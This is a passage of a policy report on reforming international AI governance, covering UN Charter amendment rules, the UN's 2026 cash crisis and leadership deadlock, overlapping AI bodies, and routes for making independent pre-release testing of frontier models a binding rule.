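The easiest changes to make are within the Secretariat, the UN's own staff. The Secretary-General runs it and appoints its members under rules that the General Assembly sets, so he can commission a risk report, open an office or name an envoy without asking governments first. Paying for them is harder, because a new post in the regular budget needs the Assembly's approval. The UN has sometimes hired well-known envoys for a dollar a year, but an envoy for future generations would also need a few paid staff. The next Secretary-General can also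 undo whatever the current one set up alone.

Article 22 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly create whatever subsidiary bodies it thinks it needs. It founded UNICEF by resolution in 1946 and the Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Budget decisions need a two-thirds majority, so if 160 states voted for or against, 81 could create an AI body but 107 would have to agree to fund it. In practice, the Assembly's budget committee looks for consensus, which gives the largest contributors more influence.

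Such a body can investigate, though it cannot give states orders. In December 2016, after vetoes had blocked the Security Council from acting on war crimes in Syria, the General Assembly voted by 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to set up an office to collect evidence of those crimes. Syria's government refused to let the investigators in, so they gathered documents, videos and testimony from abroad and shared them with prosecutors in other countries. The Assembly could create a similar office for serious AI incidents. After the July attack, such an office would have needed Hugging Face's consent to study the company's records, and OpenAI's consent to find out what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June.

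An agency with a right to inspect needs a treaty, because a state has to consent before inspectors can enter. The treaty would not require a change to the UN Charter, and no permanent member of the Security Council would have a legal veto over it. The negotiators decide how many states must ratify it before it takes effect. The IAEA's statute took effect in 1957 once 18 states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. An AI treaty could likewise require ratification by both the United States and China. Other states would then not be bound by an agreement that leaves out most frontier developers, but either country could delay the treaty indefinitely.

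### Amending the Charter

Amending the United Nations Charter takes two steps under Article 108. Two-thirds of the General Assembly's members, or 129 of 193, must first vote for the amendment. Then 129 members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must ratify it under their own constitutions. The amendment then binds every member, including those that voted against it.

Article 108 requires the votes of two thirds of all UN members, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. The Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel by 117 votes to two, which would easily meet the ordinary two-thirds requirement, where only votes for and against count, but is 12 votes short of the Article 108 threshold. Any 65 states, or a single permanent member, can block an amendment by doing nothing. In the United States, 34 of the 100 senators could be enough to prevent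 ratification.

UN members have completed this process three times in 81 years, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*.

| Adopted | In force | Time taken | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1963 | August 1965 | 20 months | Security Council grew from 11 to 15 members, and the votes it needs for a decision from seven to nine; Economic and Social Council grew from 18 to 27 |
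| December 1965 | June 1968 | 30 months | Security Council votes needed to call a review conference rose from seven to nine |
| December 1971 | September 1973 | 21 months | Economic and Social Council grew from 27 to 54 members |

All three amendments to the UN Charter changed the size of a council or the number of votes it needs. None gave a UN organ a new task or took away a permanent member's veto. Even the idle Trusteeship Council is still in the Charter, although leaders agreed in 2005 to remove it.

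Reform could also begin under Article 109, which lets two-thirds of the Assembly's members and any nine members of the Security Council call a conference to review the whole Charter. The veto does not apply to that decision, so the conference could open against the wishes of all five permanent members if nine of the ten elected members supplied the Council's votes. Each state would have one vote there, and the conference could recommend changes by a two-thirds majority. But those changes would need the same 129 ratifications, including those of all five permanent members, so any one of the five could still block them.

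The UN has tried once to review its Charter. The Charter required the General Assembly to consider a review conference at its tenth session, in 1955. The Assembly decided to hold one "at an appropriate time" and set up a committee to recommend a date, but the committee never did.

The table sorts the main proposals by the legal step each needs.

| Proposal | Legal step | Who must agree | Chief obstacle |
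|---|---|---|---|
| Special Envoy for Future Generations | Appointment by the Secretary-General | Nobody else, except on the budget | Money |
| Emergency Platform | Assembly resolution | A majority of those voting | Fear of giving the Secretary-General too much power |
| Office to investigate AI incidents, without a right to inspect | Assembly resolution under Article 22 | A majority of those voting; two-thirds for its budget | Companies could refuse to cooperate |
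| AI Risk Management Framework | Political agreement | Each government that takes part | No government has offered to draft it |
| Binding duty to report AI incidents | Security Council resolution | Nine members, with no veto | An American or Chinese veto |
| AI agency with a right to inspect | Treaty | Each state that joins | The United States and China may stay out |
| New task for the Trusteeship Council | Charter amendment | 129 states, including the five permanent members | Few governments want it enough |
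| Limit on the veto | Charter amendment | 129 states, including the five permanent members | The five would have to give up their own power |

Even reforms that are legally easy may not happen. The special envoy requires only a decision by the Secretary-General, but the post is still vacant. Governments removed the Emergency Platform from the Pact, although it needed only a resolution.

### A shortage of cash

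The UN came close to running out of cash in 2026. Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* explains that the UN depends on dues that every member must pay for the regular budget and peacekeeping, and on voluntary contributions to its agencies. The United States has cut both. Massoud (2026), in *UN warns of risk of 'imminent financial collapse'*, reports that the UN ended 2025 with a record 1.56 billion dollars in unpaid dues, more than twice the previous year's total. It cannot borrow from banks, and salaries take up about 70 per cent of the regular budget. In January, a UN official warned that without new money the organisation would have to close its New York headquarters by August and cancel the September meeting of world leaders.

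The Trump administration paid the UN nothing in 2025 and 160 million dollars in February 2026, according to The Pioneer's *US to pay $850 million of $5 billion owed to United Nations* (2026). In September it paid another 725 million towards the regular budget, about as much as the United States owes for one year. Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026) puts the remaining US debt at more than 4 billion dollars, including peacekeeping. By October, unpaid dues for the regular budget were lower than a year earlier, but unpaid dues for peacekeeping had risen from 3.7 to 4.1 billion.

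Under Article 19, a state loses its vote in the Assembly when it owes two full years of dues. Venezuela lost its vote although it owed the regular budget only about $38 million. The rule compares each country's debt with its own dues, so the United States can owe far more and still vote. The United States, which opposes UN oversight of AI, can therefore decide whether the UN has enough cash to pay its staff. China pays in full, though often late in the year, and may gain influence if Washington continues to withhold money.

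One of the UN's rules made the shortage worse. Suppose the budget is 100 million dollars, members pay 77 million and the UN spends all 77 million. Under the old rule, the unpaid 23 million counted as unspent, and the UN had to credit it to members against later dues. It could ask for only 77 million towards the next budget of 100 million. If members again paid 77 per cent of their bills, the UN would receive about 59 million.

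On 30 June the Assembly agreed to a four-year trial in which the UN returns unspent money only if it has the cash (Global Issues, *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received*, 2026). Governments changed a rule dating from the UN's early years within five months of Guterres's warning. The change needed only an Assembly vote, and without it the UN headquarters would have closed.

### The technology office and UN80

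Gill's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies supports the Scientific Panel and helps governments carry out the Global Digital Compact. It began as an envoy's team that relied heavily on donors and became a permanent office in January 2025. Fifty staff at 200,000 dollars each would cost 10 million dollars a year, only 0.3 per cent of the budget Guterres has proposed for 2027. But the UN slows hiring when cash runs short, and each empty post hurts a small office more than a large one. Voluntary contributions can fill the gap, but donors can withdraw them.

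Guterres launched UN80, a programme of cuts and mergers, in March 2025, during the UN's eightieth year. The Secretariat has since cut 3,116 posts from its regular budget, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). Guterres proposes to spend 3.3 billion dollars in 2027, 1.2 per cent less than in 2026, and to move more staff to cheaper cities, especially Nairobi.

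Mergers have gone slowly. The first will combine the UN's staff college with its training institute on 1 January 2027, according to AZERTAC's *UN General Assembly backs creation of new learning institute under UN80 reforms*. The Assembly approved it in September by 132 votes to four, after rejecting a Russian proposal to wait. The board of UNAIDS, the joint UN programme on HIV, refused Guterres's proposal to close the programme by the end of the year (Cullinan, 2026, *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation*). He also wants to merge UN Women with the UN Population Fund, a plan that worries women's organisations (Cullinan, 2026, *Controversy Over Merger Of UN Women And UNFPA Continues*).

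These disputes suggest that a UN body with its own board and outside supporters is hard to close, which should help the Scientific Panel if it gains enough supporters. The disputes also give governments a reason to hesitate before creating another such body. In a further UN80 resolution, adopted by 168 votes to four, governments agreed on principles for creating and reviewing the tasks they give the UN. RTP's *Aprovada resolução que dá continuidade às reformas das Nações Unidas* quotes Guterres as saying that the work would help the Secretariat avoid duplication. Opponents of a new AI office could cite those principles, since the ITU and UNESCO already work on AI.

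### The deadlock over the next Secretary-General

The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the Security Council's recommendation. The Council tests support in straw polls, which are informal, secret votes in which each of its 15 members marks every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". A candidate needs nine members in favour and no permanent member against (Aydogan, 2026, *UN Security Council holds first straw poll for Secretary-General Guterres' successor*). The first straw poll to choose Guterres' successor took place on 30 July 2026.

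The tenth poll, on 30 November, also failed to produce a winner. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who runs the UN's trade and development body, had 11 votes in favour and four against, including two from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates who entered the race only in October, had eight in favour and five against. One of the votes against her came from a permanent member, down from three on 20 November. Rafael Grossi of Argentina, the head of the IAEA, would bring experience of inspections, but three permanent members opposed him. Infokava notes that ten polls equal the record set in 1996, and that Guterres needed six in 2016.

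On 4 December, with less than four weeks of Guterres's term left, the Council still had no candidate, according to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, said all 15 members wanted a decision this year but might have to make "contingency plans". Some diplomats think a senior UN official could serve as caretaker. Governments have improvised before. In 1950, when the Soviet Union refused to accept a second term for Trygve Lie, the Assembly extended his term by three years without the Council. In 1961, after Dag Hammarskjöld died in office, the Assembly appointed U Thant as acting Secretary-General as part of a compromise.

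A caretaker could keep the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue going, because both already have mandates and the Dialogue has a date in May. The AI Risk Management Framework is more vulnerable, because it needs a Secretary-General who will spend much of 2027 persuading governments to take it up. A caretaker, or someone who took office late after a bitter contest, would have less standing to do that.

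### The case for rewriting the Charter

Guterres told reporters in Bridgetown that the main international institutions still reflect the world of 1945, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. No African or Latin American country has a permanent seat on the Security Council. The Council is the only UN organ that can bind every state on AI, and the United States and China, which have most of the computing power, can each veto its resolutions.

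In 2022 Guterres appointed a High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, led by former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and former Swedish prime minister Stefan Löfven. In its 2023 report, the Board asked governments to announce a Charter review conference on Security Council reform, but they did not do so in the Pact. The Article 109 coalition, a campaign group, still wants them to call one and points out that the permanent members cannot veto such a conference.

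Another reason for radical change, Day argues, is that governments keep adding small fixes, each of which solves an immediate problem but creates another layer of bureaucracy. On this view, the Scientific Panel, the Dialogue and the Bridgetown framework could occupy diplomats for years without limiting what a developer may do.

The 1963 amendment is the best evidence that a campaign could succeed. China was the only permanent member to vote for enlarging the Security Council. France and the Soviet Union voted against it, and Britain and the United States abstained. Yet all five had ratified the change by August 1965, because none wanted to be the one that denied the newly independent countries more seats. A large enough majority could put similar pressure on them today.

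The 1963 amendment that enlarged the Security Council left the permanent members' vetoes in place. Adding India, Brazil and two African countries would make the Council more representative, but the United States could still block a rule on American AI companies. If the new members also received vetoes, more governments could block it. If a conference agreed on an amendment at the end of 2028 and ratification took as long as it did for earlier Charter amendments, the change would come into force between August 2030 and the middle of 2031.

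Some diplomats fear that a review conference would reopen parts of the Charter they value, such as its commitment to human rights. Russia's attempt in 2024 to restate the ban on interference in domestic affairs shows what some governments might propose. But bad amendments would also need 129 ratifications, and Britain or France alone could block them. The bigger problem would probably be time, since small missions would struggle to follow a Charter conference and a negotiation on frontier models at once.

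### Whether small steps are enough

The UN has changed a great deal without amending its Charter. The Charter does not mention peacekeeping, which became one of the organisation's main activities. Article 23 still gives the Soviet Union a permanent seat on the Security Council, though Russia took over the seat in 1991. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met to debate every veto, normally within ten working days. If the United States vetoed a duty to report AI incidents, other governments could ask it to explain its decision there. This would make a veto more awkward to use, though the Assembly could not overturn it.

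Day also doubts that the more ambitious ideas are feasible. He questions whether states that found the Emergency Platform contentious would repurpose the Trusteeship Council. Albert Einstein argued in 1948 that only a world government could remove the danger of nuclear weapons. States have since avoided nuclear war through treaties, inspections and, on several occasions, luck. Their experience suggests that limited agreements can reduce a danger, but it gives little reason to rely on them indefinitely.

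Day wanted the Pact to mention the "rights of future generations", because he thought two or three words could later support legal challenges to pollution or weapons. Governments wrote about the "needs and interests" of future generations instead. Day's wording would have required no new institution, amendment or money, so the difficulty of amendment cannot explain why it failed. Governments seem to have understood that the word "rights" might one day expose them to such challenges.

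Incremental reforms are not enough when an unwilling company has to be inspected, because a General Assembly resolution cannot authorise the inspection. A treaty can, and its supporters do not have to reform the Security Council first. They could begin with Article 22 of the UN Charter, which allows the Assembly to create subsidiary bodies. In December 1990 the Assembly created the committee that negotiated the climate convention, and it could create one for frontier AI by majority vote at any session. The United States could not veto that decision.

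## How summits and standing bodies could divide the work

Any committee or agency that the General Assembly creates for AI will join many existing AI-governance initiatives. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites a count of 2,220 worldwide in November 2025, which appears to include national ones.

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a group of international institutions that deal with the same issue and have partly overlapping members and tasks, but no authority over one another. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004 to describe the rules on plant genes, where separate agreements on farming, biodiversity and trade all affected who could own and use the same seeds.

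Conflicts between rules may last for decades in a regime complex, a set of overlapping international agreements, because it lacks the kind of court or cabinet that can settle them within a country. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace chemicals that destroy the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. This continued after governments had begun cooperating to reduce greenhouse gases, and they did not agree to phase down hydrofluorocarbons until 2016.

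*The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) applies the term "regime complex" to AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 AI bodies and agreements by purpose and membership rules. It scores each one by adding its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. The EU's AI Act scores −2, China's planned organisation +2, and the UN's Dialogue and Panel 0. The scores rest on the researchers' reading of founding documents, and in June 2026 there was little else to assess for China's organisation. But the scores help explain why a merger is unlikely, since governments sometimes create a new body when they dislike the purpose or entry rules of an old one.

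### One body or many

The main argument for a single AI institution is that it would be powerful enough to get states to follow its rules. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) gives the example of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules are so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaching them. A single institution would also be cheaper for a small state, which could send its only AI specialist to one set of meetings.

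A single institution could also make it harder for strong states to move a dispute to whichever forum suits them, a tactic called forum shopping. When developing countries wanted the UN's trade body to deal with patents and copyright, richer countries pushed the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the poorer countries' protests.

The case against centralisation is that one large body is slow to build and hard to fix. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. If a central AI body failed, it might discredit better proposals or stand in their way, whereas the failure of one forum among many would do less damage.

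A central body would also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept its legal duties light so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, and the United States has left it twice. Similarly, the United States refused to sign the statement from the 2025 Paris AI summit but signed the one from New Delhi a year later, which contained only voluntary measures. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said the New Delhi statement's wide support showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026).

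Cihon and colleagues advised governments in 2020 to watch whether existing bodies coordinated on their own before creating a central one, because a badly designed institution could be worse than none. The case against a single body looks stronger now, since the United States would almost certainly stay out. But governments can centralise only some tasks. A shared definition of an AI incident, for example, needs no powerful institution and would be useful even if every country kept its own regulator.

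### Three ways to arrange the work

Governments could make the UN the hub, start with a small group of capable states and let others join later, or keep a loose network of separate bodies that use common tests and terms.

| | UN as hub | Small group that others join | Loose network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the agenda | The General Assembly and the Dialogue's co-chairs | The founding governments | Each body for itself |
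| Who supplies evidence | The Scientific Panel | The members' AI safety institutes | Several institutes and scientific reports |
| Who agrees rules | All 193 members, usually by consensus | The founders; later members accept what they find | Each government alone, with reference to shared tests |
| Who checks compliance | National regulators, unless a treaty creates an inspectorate | Members' regulators, who also review one another | National regulators where a law exists; elsewhere, companies report on themselves |

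Camelli and de Mooij propose using the Global Dialogue to build a single framework document with annexes that governments would negotiate, including one on evaluating frontier models. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes first coordinating UN agencies and later building a platform with more power to carry out decisions. Under either plan, countries that build no frontier models would have a say in the rules.

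However, the Dialogue does not negotiate texts, and participants in a July 2026 discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues pointed out that it has a mandate for only one more meeting. One of them thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing bodies without producing new frameworks. This is more realistic, but most AI bodies have not agreed to let the UN coordinate them.

The best precedent for a small group is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. It began with 16 members, and more than 200 countries and territories have since committed to its standards, partly because banks are wary of places it lists as poor performers. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, by a former chief of staff of the OECD, cites the task force as evidence that governments can act quickly when they begin with the problem. But a small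 group can also lose its most important member. The same article notes that President Trump pulled the United States out of the OECD's agreement on a minimum corporate tax.

PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members to combine their influence over AI companies. The signatories of the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models could form the core of such a group, but they would need to recruit more countries. Singapore was the only Asian country to support the Call at its launch, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

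A group without many developing countries would also revive their old suspicion that AI safety is a way to deny them the technology. Renata Dwan, who was on the Global Digital Compact team, told Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that some governments had asked whether this was so, as they felt the Non-Proliferation Treaty had denied them nuclear technology. She sees more agreement on safety now, but a rule written by rich countries alone could undo it.

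A loose network would avoid this by leaving each government to write its own rules. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* argues that these rules can still fit together if one instrument builds on another. For example, a company's answers to the G7's risk-management questionnaire could also help it meet the EU AI Act's transparency requirements. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) found that regional forums covering 62 per cent of the world economy already work this way, adapting shared safety aims to local needs. The framework Guterres proposed at Bridgetown is closer to this network than to a UN hub, because it would combine national rules with comparable tests.

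UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) quotes Guterres as saying that when countries agree on how to test AI and assign responsibility, "safety travels with the technology". Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, replies that countries have not agreed on what safety means. A model could pass every frontier test and still deny loans to market traders because they have no formal payslips. This is a good objection to relying on one set of tests, but not to having common tests for hacking or biological weapons. A network could add regional tests for the other harms if someone paid for them.

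### One rule from proposal to enforcement

Governments could require an independent evaluator to test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before a company releases it. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposes a similar rule, with auditors who can see a developer's systems and records and talk to its staff. The pre-release requirement would not have covered the experimental model that did most of the hacking in July 2026, because that model was not intended for release.

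If the UN were the hub, the rule would be easy to introduce, because the Call has already put the idea to UN members. The Scientific Panel could then explain how well independent tests work, though it may not recommend making them compulsory. In May 2027 governments could name testing as a priority at the second Dialogue, and they could negotiate a text for the Compact's review. Negotiators would probably drop the word "mandatory". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. If diplomats sought consensus, they would probably settle on "encouraging" tests. The rule's supporters could force and win a vote in the Assembly, but the resolution would only be a recommendation, and the rule would stall again until American and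 Chinese lawmakers adopted it.

A small group could get further, because it could agree on a standard without US consent. Its members would then make compliance a legal condition of sale. The EU has a head start because its AI Act already requires developers to evaluate their most capable models, and its voluntary code asks them to bring in outside evaluators in most cases. The EU would have to change the law to make outside testing compulsory. How long that took would depend mostly on political will, since the EU needed more than three years to adopt the AI Act but only about eight months to postpone parts of it.

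The small group's rule would be most likely to stall at enforcement. A regulator in Oslo or Singapore could ban an untested model, but local companies might depend on it, and the American government has some control over the supply. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain partnership, sought reassurance about access to frontier models after Washington put a hold on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. A government that already fears losing access will hesitate to ban a model. A sales ban would also do little about a model that anyone can download.

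Much of the testing already happens in a loose network. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. If it used the same methods as the British and Singaporean institutes, regulators elsewhere could use the results. But no member of the network can make testing compulsory for the others. Even the American order that gives the government up to 30 days' voluntary access to models does not specify what to test for, and a company could still release a model that failed.

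Given these obstacles, the institutes could write the test and keep it up to date. A group of states with large markets could make it a condition of sale. The UN could help countries without an institute use the results, and let them say which other harms need testing. Leaders would be needed mainly to make the test compulsory, a decision that might anger the US government.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* gives summits a larger role, proposing that governments use successive AI summits to turn companies' own safety frameworks into common standards. The summits have a poor record on this, since the thresholds that governments promised in Seoul never appeared in Paris. A standing body, perhaps the network of AI safety institutes, would have to keep the draft standards between summits so that a new host could not quietly drop them.

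### Where the bodies overlap

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also predicted in 2025 that the UN would take over some of the work of writing a scientific report on AI. Instead, the Scientific Panel and the International AI Safety Report both continue. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) adds to the list the Singapore Consensus on research priorities and a forthcoming report on AI safety in the global South. She says these efforts have mostly proceeded in isolation.

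Duplication causes more trouble in incident reporting. If an AI agent from a Californian company shut down a hospital in Munich in 2027, the company might have to notify California, New York and the European Commission, each with its own deadline and definition of a serious incident. The signatories of the Paris Call are also considering an international reporting mechanism. If every authority counts differently, nobody will be able to tell whether such incidents are becoming more common. California and New York have coordinated their definitions, and the OECD has a classification of incidents that others could adopt. A form based on that classification would let the company write one report and send it to every authority.

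The overlap in evaluation could do the most harm. The Paris Call's signatories promised a common framework for testing frontier models, and Guterres wants his own framework to include common approaches to testing. A Chinese government academy and a technical group at the International Telecommunication Union are working on evaluation too. If these efforts produce different tests, a company can choose the easiest one and truthfully announce that its model passed an international test.

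The bodies have few formal links. The resolution that created the Scientific Panel requires the panel's report to be presented at the Dialogue, and the second Dialogue's conclusions go to the Compact's review. The Paris Call's signatories said they would draw on the institutes' network. Other links depend on individuals and can disappear when someone changes jobs. For example, Yoshua Bengio leads both large scientific assessments.

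Finlay proposes connecting the institutes' network with the Panel. This is probably the most valuable missing link, because some institutes test models before release while the Panel relies on published research. The institutes could not pass on companies' secrets, but they could tell the Panel which tests had proved unreliable. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, propose that permanent regional meetings with their own mandate and funding help set the Dialogue's priorities. These would bring in evidence from the places where people use AI, but they would add meetings to an already full calendar.

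### When the tracks could meet

| Date | Event | What governments could do there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Next Secretary-General's term is due to begin | Find out whether the new office-holder will promote the Bridgetown framework |
| 2027, probably by May | Scientific Panel's first full report | Use its evidence on testing and incidents |
| 3–4 May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, New York | Agree on priorities, possibly including independent tests |
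| 21–22 June 2027 | Swiss AI summit, Geneva | Sign up companies and willing states to a common test |
| September 2027 to September 2028 | Assembly session that includes the Compact's review | Decide the future of the Panel and the Dialogue |
| 23 November 2027 | End of the Bridgetown year | Present the framework, if one exists |
| December 2027 | G20 summit, Manchester | Seek support from the United States, China and India |
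| 2028, no date yet | AI summit in the United Arab Emirates | Check what companies did about their Geneva promises |
| September 2028 | Review of the Pact for the Future | Turn the Pact's promises into measurable results |

Some of these dates are not firm. The Panel has promised its full report for 2027 but has not given a date, and May is likely only because the report is meant to inform the Dialogue. Tanner and colleagues also place the Compact's review in May, but governments assigned it to the Assembly session that opens in September. Because that session lasts a year, the review could come after the Bridgetown deadline, which Guterres requested and no government has to meet.

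The most useful interval is the seven weeks between the Dialogue and the Swiss summit. If governments name independent testing as a priority in New York, Switzerland could ask companies and willing states to adopt a particular test in Geneva. Seven weeks is too short to write a test, so the institutes would need a draft ready before May. Switzerland and the Dialogue's co-chairs could agree on this plan in January.

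Britain's G20 presidency offers a different opportunity, because the United States and China are both members. According to Libnanews (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to advance international standards and draw on the British AI Security Institute. G20 leaders also decide by consensus, so they are unlikely to agree on compulsory tests. They might accept a common definition of an AI incident, which would require little extra from the United States and China, since both need one for their own channel.

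The Compact's review matters most for the UN bodies. The Dialogue cannot meet after May 2027 unless governments renew its mandate at the review or earlier. The Panel's members can serve until early 2029, but without the Dialogue they would have no regular meeting at which ministers had to hear their report.
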